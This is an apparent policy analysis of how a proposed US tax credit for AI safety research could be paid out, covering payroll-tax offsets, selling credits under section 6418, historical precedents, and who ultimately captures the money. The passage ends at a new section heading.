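Anthropic would owe about $310 million of Medicare tax on the roughly $21 billion of stock units that may vest each year, enough to absorb the credit on more than $1.2 billion of safety spending. The deduction for the same shares may well leave the company with no income tax to set an ordinary credit against, but it would still be able to offset its payroll tax.

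This would work only if the offset covered Medicare tax. An offset against Social Security tax alone, which is all the start-up option allowed until 2023, would miss almost all of it.

### Developers that spend mainly on computing

A company pays payroll tax on wages but not on the computing power it rents. If a safety credit covered rented computing, as the research credit does, a developer running safety experiments on rented chips could earn a large credit but owe very little payroll tax to use it against.

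The table compares two developers that each have $5 billion of costs and earn the $25 million example credit every year.

| | Mainly staff | Mainly computing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees on $500,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Wages | $2.5bn | $250m |
| Computing and other costs | $2.5bn | $4.75bn |
| Employer's payroll tax | $93.4m | $9.3m |
| Credit it can use each year | $25m | $9.3m |

The second developer does just as much safety work, but the credit on its first $37 million of safety spending cancels its entire payroll tax, so it has to carry forward almost $16 million of credit every year.

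A safety team generates far less payroll tax than credit, even if it spends nothing on computing. If the whole $100 million went on salaries of $500,000, the developer would employ 200 people and owe about $3.7 million in payroll tax on their wages. It would have to offset the rest of the credit against tax on other employees. At that salary, a developer needs about $670 million of total wages to use the example credit in a year.

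The ordinary research credit is closer in size to payroll tax. Wages made up 70% of qualifying research spending in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. If researchers earn less than the Social Security limit, the payroll tax on those wages is about 5.4 cents per dollar of research spending, not far below the average research credit of 6.5 cents.

Tying the money to payroll guards against sham claims better than a plain refund, but it favours developers with large staffs for reasons unrelated to safety. Congress would also need to replace the lost payroll tax from general revenue, or the credit would take money from Social Security and Medicare. A refund with a payroll-based cap would give similar protection against sham claims, and Congress could set the cap well above the payroll tax a company owes.

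## Letting the developer sell the credit

A developer that owes no tax could get cash for a nonrefundable credit by selling it to a company that does owe tax. US energy companies have been able to sell credits this way since 2023, typically for a little over 90 cents per dollar of credit. Companies can't legally sell the research credit, so Congress would have to make a safety credit transferable.

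A developer that sold the $25 million example credit at 93 cents on the dollar would get about $22 million after costs. It might get only about $18 million if buyers doubted that the work qualified.

### How a sale works

Congress created the market for energy credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which added section 6418 to the tax code. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Credit Transfers and Direct Payments in the Inflation Reduction Act* (2024) describes it as a way to extend the full value of the credits to companies with little or no tax to pay. In practice, sellers get somewhat less because buyers pay less than a dollar for each dollar of tax savings.

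Under the same rules, an AI developer would do its safety work, calculate the credit and register it with the IRS, as companies do for elective payment. The developer would then agree on a price with a buyer, and both companies would attach a transfer statement to their tax returns. The buyer would subtract the $25 million from its own tax bill as if it had done the safety work itself.

The Internal Revenue Code requires the buyer to be unrelated to the seller and to pay in cash. The seller owes no tax on the price, and the buyer can't deduct it. If a buyer pays $23.25 million for the example credit, the developer keeps the whole price and the buyer gains $1.75 million.

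A developer could split its credit among several buyers, but no buyer could resell its part. Section 6418 also excludes credits carried forward from earlier years, so a developer that carried a credit forward in the hope of making a profit couldn't sell it later.

After a sale, the developer's past losses and older credits would no longer limit the use of the credit, but the buyer's own general business credit limit would still apply. A company that already cancels 75% of its tax with business credits couldn't use another one that year, so it would have little reason to buy.

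The ban on deducting the price protects the Treasury. If a buyer willing to bear an after-tax cost of $23.25 million could deduct the price, it could offer $29.4 million, because the deduction would save it $6.2 million. The developer's losses would shelter it from tax on the payment, so a $25 million credit would cost the Treasury about $31 million that year. Congressional staff described a similar deal in the Senate Finance Committee's *Safe Harbor Leasing* (1981), the record of a hearing on an earlier scheme. A loss-making company would have collected $150,000 for a $100,000 credit, and the purchase would have cost the buyer $81,000 after tax.

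### Which credits companies can sell

PolicyRisk's *Transfer of certain credits* (2026) lists 12 credits that companies can sell, all for energy, fuel or related manufacturing. Neither the research credit nor the chip credit is on the list.

The 2025 tax act left section 6418 in place but ended many of the underlying credits early, according to the accounting firm Eide Bailly. For example, wind and solar projects that began construction after July 4, 2026 must start operating by the end of 2027 to qualify for the main electricity credits. The supply of credits will fall slowly, because a qualifying wind farm can earn the production credit for ten years.

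A smaller supply of energy credits could raise the price of a safety credit, but I wouldn't count on it, because the same act gave profitable companies larger deductions. Those deductions leave the companies with less tax to offset, so they have less use for purchased credits.

### Prices and costs

Energy credits typically sell for 90 to 93 cents per dollar of credit, according to PolicyRisk. This source is weak because it gives a range without a sample of sales, but the IRS publishes no price series to check it against. Estimates of the market's size also come mainly from brokers, who put it in the tens of billions of dollars a year and have an interest in making it look large.

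The table shows the sale of the example credit at 93 cents on the dollar and, in a pessimistic case, at 80 cents. Brokers, lawyers and accountants are assumed to cost 2% of the credit. The developer also buys $30 million of insurance, which would cover the credit's buyer if the IRS disallowed the whole credit and added a 20% penalty. The premium is 2.5% of the insured amount in the first case and 5% in the second.

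| $ million | Sold at 93 cents | Sold at 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 23.25 | 20.00 |
| Brokers, lawyers and accountants | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Insurance | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| Left for the developer | 22.00 | 18.00 |

Either sale is much better for the developer than carrying the credit forward for 15 years, which is worth $13.6 million. But a developer that expects to owe tax soon might do better to keep the credit. At a 4.2% interest rate, $22 million now is worth about as much as using the full credit in three years, and $18 million now is worth about as much as using it in eight years. At 10%, the equivalent waits are a little over one year and about three and a half years.

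OpenAI would therefore probably sell at either price. Anthropic might keep its credit if buyers offered only 80 cents, provided its older research credits wouldn't delay its use of the new one for long.

A sale could also bring the developer money sooner than a refund. The buyer can count the credit towards the tax instalments it pays during the year, so it may be willing to pay for the credit before the developer files its return.

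### When the IRS disallows a credit

If the IRS decides that a credit was too large, it collects the difference from the buyer, plus a 20% penalty. The buyer avoids the penalty if it can show reasonable cause, for example that it checked the seller's records properly and had good reason to rely on them.

Suppose a quarter of the developer's $100 million turned out to be ordinary product work. A buyer of the whole credit would owe $6.25 million in tax and a $1.25 million penalty. The total, $7.5 million, is more than four times the $1.75 million it expected to gain. The rules would no longer bar the buyer from deducting what it paid for the disallowed credit. Under the formula Mondaq gives, that is a quarter of the $23.25 million price, or about $5.8 million, so the deduction might save it $1.2 million.

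Buyers protect themselves by checking the seller's records, buying insurance and asking the seller to promise to cover any loss. That promise helps only if the seller can still pay when the IRS finishes its audit. Anthropic could easily repay $7.5 million, but a start-up might have closed by then.

A seller can also protect the buyer by keeping part of the credit. CustomsMobile reproduces an example from the regulations in which a company earns a $100 credit, sells $75 of it and keeps $25. The IRS then cuts the credit to $60. The first $25 of the $40 cut comes out of the seller's share, so the buyer loses only $15 and owes $18 with the penalty.

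An AI developer could do the same with the example credit. If it kept a quarter and sold the rest, the buyer would lose nothing unless the IRS disallowed more than a quarter of the credit. Suppose this persuaded a buyer to pay 93 cents without insurance. The developer would receive $17.4 million, pay $0.5 million in fees and carry forward the remaining $6.25 million of credit, worth about $3.4 million after a 15-year wait. The total of $20.3 million is less than an insured sale at 93 cents would bring, but well above the $18 million from a sale at 80 cents.

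### Would a safety credit sell for less?

Some energy credits are easy for a buyer to check. A wind farm calculates its production credit by multiplying the electricity it sells by a fixed rate, and the credit's buyer can confirm the amount of electricity from meter readings. No similar measurement can show whether an experiment was safety research, because a team that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be doing alignment work, improving a product or both.

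But buyers also pay for credits that depend on the cost of a project, and companies have argued with the government over those costs for years. In July 2026 a federal court ruled on six California wind projects known as Alta Wind, ending a 13-year dispute over their value, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). The two sides disagreed partly over how much profit the developer could include in the cost. The court allowed 15% for one project and 20% for the others.

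The Alta Wind case concerned a cash grant that the government offered in place of the credit after the 2008 financial crisis. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Tackling Climate Change with Tax Credits* (2024) says that some companies inflated their claims for these grants. The Treasury became so suspicious that it started routinely paying less than companies requested. Companies can now sell the investment credit, which uses the same definition of cost as the grant.

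So a credit can sell even if it is hard to measure. But nobody disputed that Alta Wind had built wind farms. The dispute was over how much they were worth, so only part of the money was at risk. With a safety credit, the IRS could decide that an entire project was the wrong kind of work.

This risk could lower the price a lot. If an uninsured buyer sees a one-in-five chance of losing a quarter of the example credit, its expected loss is $1.5 million, or 6 cents per dollar of credit. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole credit, its expected loss is $3 million, or 12 cents per dollar, which would be enough to cut a price of 93 cents to 81 cents.

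The buyer's checks would help less than they do with a wind farm. An engineer can inspect a turbine, but few outsiders could judge whether a set of training experiments met the law's definition, and the developer might not want to show them the experiments. The term "human-AI collaboration" in Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, for example, could describe almost any improvement to a chatbot, so buyers would reasonably worry that the IRS might read it more narrowly than the seller did.

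I expect a safety credit would at first sell for several cents less per dollar of credit than an energy credit, and for much less if the seller were small. The discount might shrink after the IRS audits a few claims, because buyers and insurers would know what the IRS accepts. The government could also approve the credit before the sale, and some evidence suggests that this works.

### New Jersey's program for losses and research credits

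New Jersey has let small technology companies sell their unused state tax losses and research credits since 1999. The state's Economic Development Authority (NJEDA) decides which companies qualify, and the state tax office determines how much the losses and credits are worth. After both steps, the company can sell them to a profitable, unaffiliated company that pays tax in New Jersey.

The market price is generally 88 to 94 cents on the dollar, according to NJEDA's *Technology Business Tax Certificate Transfer (NOL) Program at a Glance* (2026), and the legal minimum is 80. These prices are the best evidence of what a safety credit might sell for. The sellers are young, unprofitable companies, and some of what they sell is credits for research, which is hard to verify. Their prices are still close to those for federal energy credits, probably in large part because the state has already set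 the value.

The program's fees are low. NJEDA's *Technology Business Tax Certificate Transfer (NOL) Program* lists a $10,000 state fee for a company with $1 million of tax benefits. If the company sells those benefits for 90 cents on the dollar, it keeps $890,000 before paying any advisers. But the process is slow. Companies had to apply by June 30, 2026, and have until April 15, 2027 to complete their sales.

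No frontier AI developer could take part. A company can't have more than 224 employees, an operating profit in either of the last two years, or a profitable parent. It can sell at most $20 million of benefits over its lifetime, and all sellers together are limited to $75 million a year. Three credits like the one in the example would use up a federal program of that size. Approving each claim in advance might still be practical for a safety credit, since only a handful of developers would account for most of the money.

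*Study finds NOL program fuels $28B in economic impact* (Fazelpoor, 2025) reports that the program had cost New Jersey $1.35 billion by May 2025. The study attributes $2.84 billion of tax revenue to the program and finds that 72% of the companies are still operating, twice the industry average. These results probably overstate the program's effect, because it accepts only companies that have intellectual property and accounts prepared by an independent accountant, and such companies are more likely to survive anyway. Some of the tax revenue would also have come in without the program.

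### Wind developers offered credits or cash

Before 2023, a wind developer with no tax to pay usually had to take on a bank or other investor as a partner. The investor put money into the wind farm in return for most of its tax benefits, an arrangement called tax equity. The Climate Policy Initiative (2012) estimated that developers using tax equity received only two-thirds of the incentives' value.

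Carrying the credits forward was worse. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory modelled a wind project and found that the production credit was worth $15.7 per megawatt-hour to an owner that owed enough tax to use it. It was worth only $2.7, about 17% as much, to an owner that had to carry its tax benefits forward.

The best-known estimate of the gap between credits and cash comes from economist Johnston's 2019 study of the temporary grant program. Between 2009 and 2012, a wind developer could choose between the production credit, which paid for each unit of electricity over ten years, and a cash grant of 30% of the project's cost. Johnston found that developers valued each dollar of tax credit at 85 cents. At that rate, the example credit would be worth $21.25 million.

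Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney (2021), in *Investment versus Output Subsidies*, question this estimate because it assumes that the form of the subsidy did not affect how much electricity a wind farm produced. They find that wind farms that took the grant produced 10% to 12% less than they would have with the credit. An owner that earns a credit on every unit of electricity loses more when a turbine breaks, so the owner has a stronger reason to fix it quickly. The 85-cent figure is therefore only a rough guide. It also applies to the old partnerships, which were more complicated than a sale under section 6418.

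Buyers can also disappear. During the financial crisis, more than half of the tax equity investors in wind power left the market, as Aldy and colleagues recount, because a bank that makes no profit has no use for tax credits. Congress introduced the cash grant partly in response. A safety credit would face the same problem in a recession, when a loss-making developer might need the money most. Congress could guard against this by letting developers take the credit in cash if they couldn't find a buyer at a reasonable price.

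### Safe harbor leasing, 1981 to 1983

Congress first tried a broad market in federal tax benefits in 1981. It had just given companies much larger deductions for new equipment, and many didn't have enough income to use them. New rules, known as safe harbor leasing, let these companies sell the deductions and the investment credit through a nominal sale of the equipment.

In an example from the hearing, a loss-making company buys a machine for $1 million and "sells" it to a profitable company for $200,000 in cash and an $800,000 loan note. The loss-making company then rents the machine back for what the profitable company owes on the note, so the payments cancel out. After 15 years it buys the machine back for $1. The machine never moves, and the only money that really changes hands is the $200,000. The profitable company is the owner for tax purposes, so it gets tax savings worth $321,000.

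The seller in this example gets only 62 cents for each dollar of tax savings. The Treasury told the Senate Finance Committee that real sellers would get almost all the benefit, because buyers would compete for the deals. The Treasury assumed in its calculation that a buyer would pay the full value of the savings and that the seller would soon be profitable enough to use the deductions it kept.

Later estimates were lower. The Treasury found that sellers received 84.5% of the benefit, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (1982). The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that sellers received 76.5%, buyers 21.5% and middlemen 2%. On the Joint Committee's figures, a developer would get $19.1 million for the example credit.

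The market grew quickly. Riley, in *Safe Harbor Leasing, 1981 and 1982*, counts more than $22 billion of leased property in 1981 and another $15 billion in 1982. Lawyers, accountants and brokers collected $267 million in fees, or 0.7% of the property's value. The cash payments were also a small fraction of that value. If they averaged 20% to 30% of it, as in examples from the time, the fees were roughly 2% to 4% of the cash.

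The weakest companies, such as Chrysler, had the most trouble finding buyers because the original rules could have penalised the buyer if the seller went bankrupt. Chrysler lobbied the Treasury, which changed the rule in October 1981. Chrysler then sold the tax benefits on nearly $150 million of equipment to General Electric's finance company for $26 million, according to the Multinational Monitor (1981). A safety credit would need a similar protection, so that a buyer wouldn't lose the credit if the developer later failed.

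Congress turned against safe harbor leasing within a year. The Joint Committee expected the annual cost to rise from $3.2 billion in 1982 to $9.5 billion in 1986, at a time of large budget deficits. Some profitable companies bought enough tax benefits to eliminate their tax bills, and others that already owed no tax sold their spare credits. The economist Alan Greenspan called the rules "food stamps for undernourished corporations". In September 1982 Congress limited how much tax a buyer could avoid and ended the scheme for most property after 1983.

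It isn't clear how much new investment the scheme produced. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen surveyed 31 sellers and 11 buyers, and 71% said the rules hadn't affected their past investments. That is partly because the rules also covered equipment that companies had bought earlier in 1981, before the law existed. But 42% said they would delay or reduce future spending if Congress repealed the rules.

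Section 6418 lets companies sell the energy credit itself, so the current market avoids the fake leases. But a profitable company can still sell credits it can't use. To avoid complaints about such sales, Congress could follow New Jersey and let only loss-making developers with no profitable parent sell their credits.

### Selling to a competitor

Google, Meta and Microsoft owe large amounts of tax, so they are natural buyers for a safety credit. They also compete with the developers that would sell it. Large technology companies have invested in tax credits before. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2018), which opposes wind subsidies, named Facebook (now Meta) and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the investors in wind tax credits.

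A competitor that bought the example credit at 93 cents on the dollar would gain $1.75 million before its own costs, a tiny amount for a group with tens of billions of dollars of profit. It also could not easily force the price down, because the tax saving would be worth as much to a bank or a supermarket chain. Oil refiners were the biggest buyers under safe harbor leasing.

Confidential information is a more serious concern. A careful buyer would want to see what the safety team did and what it cost, including how much computing power it used. Anthropic would be reluctant to show this to Google's AI researchers. It could sell to a company outside the industry, or have an independent firm check the records and give the buyer only a conclusion. If the government had already approved the credit, the buyer would have less need to look at the research.

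Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI probably wouldn't stop them from buying the developers' credits, because two companies generally count as related only if one owns more than half of the other. Each investor knows its developer well, which might make it more willing to trust the developer's claim to the credit.

These investors also sell computing power to the developers, which makes the price of the credit harder to police. The regulation that Tax Notes reproduces bars a company from transferring a credit if it receives anything other than cash in connection with the sale, so Microsoft couldn't pay OpenAI partly in free computing time. But the two companies have contracts worth many billions of dollars, and Microsoft could make up for a low price on the credit by charging OpenAI slightly less for computing. That discount wouldn't appear in the sale contract, and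 the IRS would find it very difficult to detect.

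## Working out who ends up with the money

A nonrefundable safety credit of $25 million would be worth the full amount to Google and might be worth nothing to OpenAI. Paying the credit in cash would almost close that gap. Either way, the shareholders of the largest claimants would probably keep most of the money, because those companies would do most of the safety work without a credit.

The company that claims a credit isn't always the one that gains from it. It may have to pay its researchers more, or sell the credit for less than its face value. "Capture" refers to who is better off once pay, prices and contracts have adjusted.

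### The example credit under four designs

The table shows what the example credit is worth today to five kinds of claimant, at a 4.2% interest rate. The payroll-tax offset has no cap and no limit on receipts.

| Value of the $25m credit ($m) | Nonrefundable | Refundable | Payroll-tax offset | Transferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab inside a taxpaying group | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Independent lab near profit | 13.6–22.1 | 24.0 | Just under 24 | 18.0–22.1 |
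| Independent lab deep in loss | 0–16.6 | 24.0 | Just under 24 | 18.0–22.0 |
| Start-up without revenue | Under 2.5 | 24.0 | 7.7 a year | 18.0 |
| Nonprofit evaluator | 0 | 24.0 | 7.7 a year | 0 |

The two independent labs make their first taxable profits after three and ten years. The higher nonrefundable figures assume no older credits. The lower ones assume $4 billion of older credits and a steady income of $10 billion once the lab is profitable. On those assumptions, the lab deep in loss would reach the example credit in year 22, two years after it expired. The lower sale figures assume a price of 80 cents per dollar of credit.

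Both labs have 5,000 well-paid employees, so the payroll offset works almost as well as a refund. If the lab deep in loss had only 500 employees and spent most of its money on computing, it could use only $9.3 million of its credits a year.

A real start-up or nonprofit evaluator would spend a few million dollars on safety, so the table scales that spending up to $100 million and assumes it all goes to salaries of $150,000. At that salary, either organization could use $7.7 million of credit a year against payroll tax. If it earned the credit every year, more than two-thirds of the credit would accumulate unused.

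The start-up's nonrefundable figure comes from Pecoraro and colleagues, who estimate that young, small companies that carried forward both research deductions and research credits will use only about 10% of those credits before they expire. That would be $2.5 million of the example credit, before discounting for the wait.

The nonprofit gets nothing from a transferable credit because section 6418 doesn't let tax-exempt organisations sell credits. It would get the payroll offset only if Congress dropped the rule that excludes such organisations.

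### The advantage for profitable groups

Suppose Google and OpenAI each want to hire a safety researcher for $1 million a year. With a nonrefundable credit, the researcher costs Google $750,000. If OpenAI's credit is going to expire, the same person costs OpenAI the full $1 million. Google could offer $1.33 million and still pay no more than OpenAI after the credit. (Google also gets the benefit of deducting the salary sooner.)

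The credit could affect where safety researchers work, and it would give the weakest incentive to some of the companies building the most powerful systems. It would not decide who wins the market for AI, because the difference between $25 million and $13.6 million is about an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

It would also affect the independent labs differently. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nolan, before rising computing costs returned it to a loss. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion of cash in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic's position could soon be closer to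 Google's than to OpenAI's.

Minimum taxes could reduce or reverse the profitable groups' advantage. The corporate alternative minimum tax has little effect by itself, because business credits can offset it. But a group whose research credits already reach the general business credit limit would have to wait to use its safety credit too.

The base erosion and anti-abuse tax (BEAT) is a bigger threat. It applies to some large multinationals that make big deductible payments to their foreign affiliates, and it tops up their regular tax to a minimum level. The top-up is the gap between that minimum and the regular tax after subtracting most credits. Each dollar of an ordinary credit therefore cuts the regular tax by a dollar and raises the top-up by a dollar, which leaves the company no better off.

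The research credit has a special exemption from the calculation of the base erosion and anti-abuse tax (BEAT). Rao and Simcoe warned that the exemption would end in 2026, but the 2025 tax act kept it. Unless Congress gave the safety credit the same exemption, a group paying BEAT could get less from the credit than Anthropic would.

The advantage also shrinks as independent labs become profitable. A lab that starts paying tax in three years and has no older credits gets only $2.9 million less than Google. But a lab with a large stock of older credits has to use those first, so it is still at a disadvantage after it becomes profitable.

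### Researchers' pay

Some of the credit will go to researchers, because a company that wants more safety work has to attract people to do it. If few people have the right skills, companies will mostly bid up the pay of those who do.

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) gives the standard warning that money meant to support research can partly end up as higher pay for scientists. Most research spending goes on pay, and the number of scientists responds only slowly to higher wages. Using US survey data, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often work on defence. Ordinary estimates of how much research such policies produce may therefore be 30% to 50% too high.

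For a lab that would otherwise wait 15 years to use its credit, a refund would lead to about $6 million of extra safety spending, assuming the lab responds like a typical large company. If that figure overstates the extra work by as much as Goolsbee found, the refund would produce only $4 million to $4.6 million of extra work, and the rest would go to higher pay for the same work.

A textbook formula shows what the split depends on:

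Researchers' share = D ÷ (D + S)

D is the percentage by which employers increase their hiring when the cost of a researcher falls by 1%. S is the percentage by which the number of available researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. Suppose every employer gets the credit, all the money goes on salaries and D is 0.5. If S is also 0.5, researchers get half of the $25 million. If S is 2, they get a fifth, or $5 million.

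For safety research, S could be fairly high. Many engineers who work on model capabilities could move to safety work, so a modest pay rise might attract a lot of them. But very few people have years of experience in alignment, and a sudden subsidy would probably raise their pay a good deal before the number of such researchers grew.

Later studies look at tax incentives rather than federal spending. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) uses data on Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004. When the share of researchers' wages covered by the Dutch scheme rose by 10%, wages rose by about 2%, and by slightly more in the long run.

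*Who benefits from tax incentives?* examines a large French corporate tax credit based on how many low-paid workers a company employed. It finds that workers received half of the gain, but most of that went to highly skilled people who already worked there. Low-skilled workers got no pay rise, although nearly all of them counted towards the credit.

Tavakoli (2024), in *R&D Expenditures, Rents, and Wage Inequality*, finds a similar pattern for Canada's research credit. At research-intensive companies, a 10% increase in spending eligible for the higher credit rate raised existing employees' earnings by about 0.7%. The gains went to skilled employees with more than a few years at the company. The mix of staff barely changed, so the companies seem to have paid the same kinds of people more. The companies' profits also rose.

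The paper is an unfinished draft missing several checks, so its exact figures deserve little weight. It finds that most of the extra research spending went to the companies' own staff, whereas Agrawal and colleagues, who studied the same Canadian credit, found a larger increase in spending on outside contractors.

Higher pay for existing staff isn't always a waste. Tavakoli finds that skilled employees became slightly more likely to stay. In small companies, a rise may also be delayed payment for earlier work. Howell and Brown (2023), in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, find that a one-off government research grant raised average earnings at small companies by 2.9%, with only people who already worked there benefiting. They attribute this to employees having accepted low pay while the company was short of money. According to a summary by the research institute IZA, they expect large companies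 with plenty of cash to react quite differently.

A very large employer may be able to keep more of the credit. *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2025) finds that US companies can hold down inventors' pay by hiring fewer of them, and that larger employers have more power to do this. That power may be weaker in AI, where a few rich companies compete for the same people.

Higher pay would hurt employers that can't use the credit. Goolsbee argues that government funding reduces private research at companies that don't receive it, because they have to pay the higher wages too. Under a nonrefundable credit, a nonprofit evaluator would get no money and would have to compete with Google's subsidised offers. If Google hired away the evaluator's staff, the credit would pay for safety work that had only moved from one employer to another.

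### Computing suppliers

If the safety credit covers rented computing, as the research credit does, some of the money will pass through developers to cloud companies. ITIF's *Estimated State-Level Employment Impact of Enhancing Federal R&D Tax Incentives* (2023) reports that the costs the research credit covers, mainly wages, supplies and rented computing, make up almost two-thirds of business research spending.

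Microsoft could receive a large share of OpenAI's credit. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. (Cost of revenue is mostly the cost of running models for customers, so the share of safety spending could be different.)

But Microsoft gains only its profit on the extra sales, because it has to buy chips and electricity to provide the computing. If a refund led OpenAI to spend $6 million more on safety, and half of that went on computing from Microsoft, Microsoft would receive an extra $3 million and keep only part of it as profit.

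Suppliers would gain more if the credit raised the price of computing, but the example credit is far too small to do that. A much larger programme might raise it somewhat while computing is scarce, and Anthropic's filing states that capacity bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. When computing is scarce, using more of it for safety would also leave less for everything else.

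None of this is a good reason to exclude computing from the credit. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team working on severe risks from AI. Haykel quotes Jan Leike, one of the team's departing leaders, as saying that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A credit that covered only salaries would do little to help a team with that problem.

### Shareholders and credit buyers

Most of the credit would reward work that large companies would have done anyway. If Google did $100 million of safety work with the full 25% credit, and responded to the credit like a typical large company, it would have done about $89 million without it. Roughly $22 million of its $25 million credit would therefore go to that $89 million of work, and Google's shareholders would keep whatever part of the $22 million didn't end up in researchers' pay.

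AI developers may respond even less than this calculation assumes. Its estimate for large companies comes from *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), which also finds that tax incentives are less effective for companies that do a lot of research, as frontier AI developers do.

Customers probably wouldn't see lower prices, because the credit depends on how much safety research a developer does and doesn't reduce the cost of serving one more customer. They might get safer products. Shareholders and researchers also overlap more than usual, because AI developers pay their employees partly in shares. A safety researcher at Anthropic could gain from the credit through both higher pay and a higher share price.

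When a credit is transferable, more parties take a share of the public money. On the earlier figures, the buyer, advisers and insurers, who do no safety work, would together take $3 million (12%) of the example credit at a price of 93 cents on the dollar, and $7 million (28%) at 80 cents. A refund would avoid the buyer's share, although the developer would still need accountants.

### Paying only for increased spending

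A credit that covered only increases in spending would leave less of the money with shareholders. Suppose Congress set a permanent baseline of $80 million for a developer that now spends $100 million on safety work. The credit would be $5 million instead of $25 million, but each extra dollar of spending would still earn the developer 25 cents. If the developer would have spent $89 million without the credit, about $2 million of the credit would pay for work it would have done anyway, compared with about $22 million if the credit covered all spending.

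If the baseline is last year's spending, a taxpaying developer that spends an extra dollar gets 25 cents more credit this year but 25 cents less the next, so it gains only about one cent, from having the money a year earlier. A developer that can't use any credits for three years gains nothing, because it would use the extra credit in the same year that it would have used the lost one.

The version of the research credit that most companies use has a milder form of this problem. Rao and Simcoe report that in 2013 the problem reduced the reward for extra research from 9% to 5%. Under the original 1981 credit, the reward was negative for some companies.

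A moving baseline also favours erratic spending. A developer that alternates between $50 million and $150 million a year earns a $25 million credit every second year. A rival that spends $100 million every year does the same amount of work but earns nothing. New companies do well at first, because all their spending counts as an increase. A start-up that spent $3 million on safety in its first year would earn $750,000, but it would earn nothing the next year if it spent the same amount.

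A permanent baseline avoids these problems but becomes outdated. In 1989 Congress tied the research credit to how much companies had spent on research from 1984 to 1988, and that baseline became less relevant as companies merged or changed their business. This would happen much faster in AI. If a developer's safety budget grew from $80 million to $800 million, the old baseline would exclude only a tenth of its spending from the credit.

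Pay rises complicate every version, because higher pay counts as higher spending. If any increase in spending made the full amount eligible for the credit, a developer could give its $100 million safety team a 1% pay rise and collect $25.25 million without doing any more safety work. Congress could avoid this by measuring increases in staff time and computing rather than in spending, although that would be harder for the IRS to check.

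### Would cash for a loss-making lab fund capabilities?

A common worry about refunds is that they would help a lab build more powerful systems. The argument has four premises:

1. The lab would have done much of the safety work anyway.
2. A refund for that work leaves the lab with money it can spend on something else.
3. The lab is short of cash, so it will spend the money on capabilities instead of raising less from investors.
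4. The extra capability work adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

The premise about existing work is largely right for a big lab. Suppose Congress starts paying a $24 million refund to a lab with losses so deep that it would never have used a nonrefundable credit. If the lab responds like a typical large company, its spending on safety work rises from $89 million to $100 million. The lab now pays $76 million of that itself, so it does $11 million more safety work and still has $13 million left over.

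The amount left over depends on how strongly the lab responds to the refund. A lab that responded like a typical small company would have done only $75 million of safety work without the refund. It would now be spending about $1 million more of its own money, so the refund would free nothing for capabilities.

Some evidence suggests that public money can replace private research money. Wallsten found that US government research grants to small companies reduced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar and had no effect on employment. Unlike a grant, which is a fixed sum, a credit increases as the company does more qualifying work. A capped refund is closer to a grant, because a lab over the cap gets no discount on extra safety work, so almost all of the money is free for other uses.

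The premise about cash is weak for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that it has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic isn't already paying for a capability project, a lack of $13 million is very unlikely to be the reason.

OpenAI needs a lot more outside money, so the premise is more plausible in its case. But $13 million is less than a twentieth of 1% of what OpenAI spent in 2025. If all of it went to capabilities, capability work would hardly change, while safety work would rise by 12%. The refund would increase risk only if a dollar of extra capability work did nearly as much harm as a dollar of extra safety work did good. That is possible, particularly if the safety work is poor, but it isn't the natural assumption given how much more labs spend on capabilities than on safety.

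The best reply to the argument is that a refund lowers the cost of the next safety project but not the next capability project. A research director choosing between them would pay 76 cents on the dollar for the safety work and full price for the capability work.

Giving a profitable group a nonrefundable credit would also free up money for capabilities. On the same assumptions, Google would have about $14 million left over. So anyone who rejects refunds for this reason should probably reject the whole credit, unless they think that only loss-making labs are short of cash.

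Mislabelling capability work as safety research is a more serious concern, because the credit could then pay for that work directly. Narrowing the definition of safety research would do more to prevent this than refusing refunds, because profitable companies can mislabel their work too.

### The case for keeping the credit nonrefundable

A nonrefundable credit keeps public money from going to companies that fail before they owe tax or that fabricate research to get a refund. It also gives the IRS more time to audit a claim when the company won't use the credit for years. These protections matter most when the claimant is small.

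Keeping the credits nonrefundable also saves money where refunds would probably achieve the least, since large companies would receive almost all of the refunds but respond weakly to lower research costs.

Congress could instead limit refunds to smaller companies, but Pecoraro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that research by larger, better-connected companies may benefit other companies more. Safety work may be similar, because a method that a frontier lab develops can protect hundreds of millions of users, and competitors can copy it if the lab publishes it.

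Loss-making companies also have a tax advantage that the comparison table leaves out. A taxpaying company that makes a $10 million profit from new research owes $2.1 million in tax. A company with large past losses can use them to offset 80% of that profit and owe only $420,000, although it then can't save those losses for later. Pecoraro and colleagues note that this partly makes up for the delay in using deductions and credits. The advantage is much smaller for safety research, which is worth subsidising because it often earns the company little.

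The case for a nonrefundable credit is strongest for a lab that is close to making a profit. If the safety credit had its own limit, a full refund would make the credit worth only about $2 million more to such a lab, so Congress could reasonably decide that the extra risk of fraud isn't worth it.

The case is much weaker for a lab ten years from its first tax bill, because even with a separate limit the credit would be worth only $16.6 million. Congress could pay nonprofits in cash, since no change to the limit would help them, and keep the credit nonrefundable for everyone else. OpenAI would then have one of the weakest incentives of any large developer, which is hard to justify if the credit is meant to make the most powerful systems safer.

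## Writing the rule so that payments arrive and can be recovered

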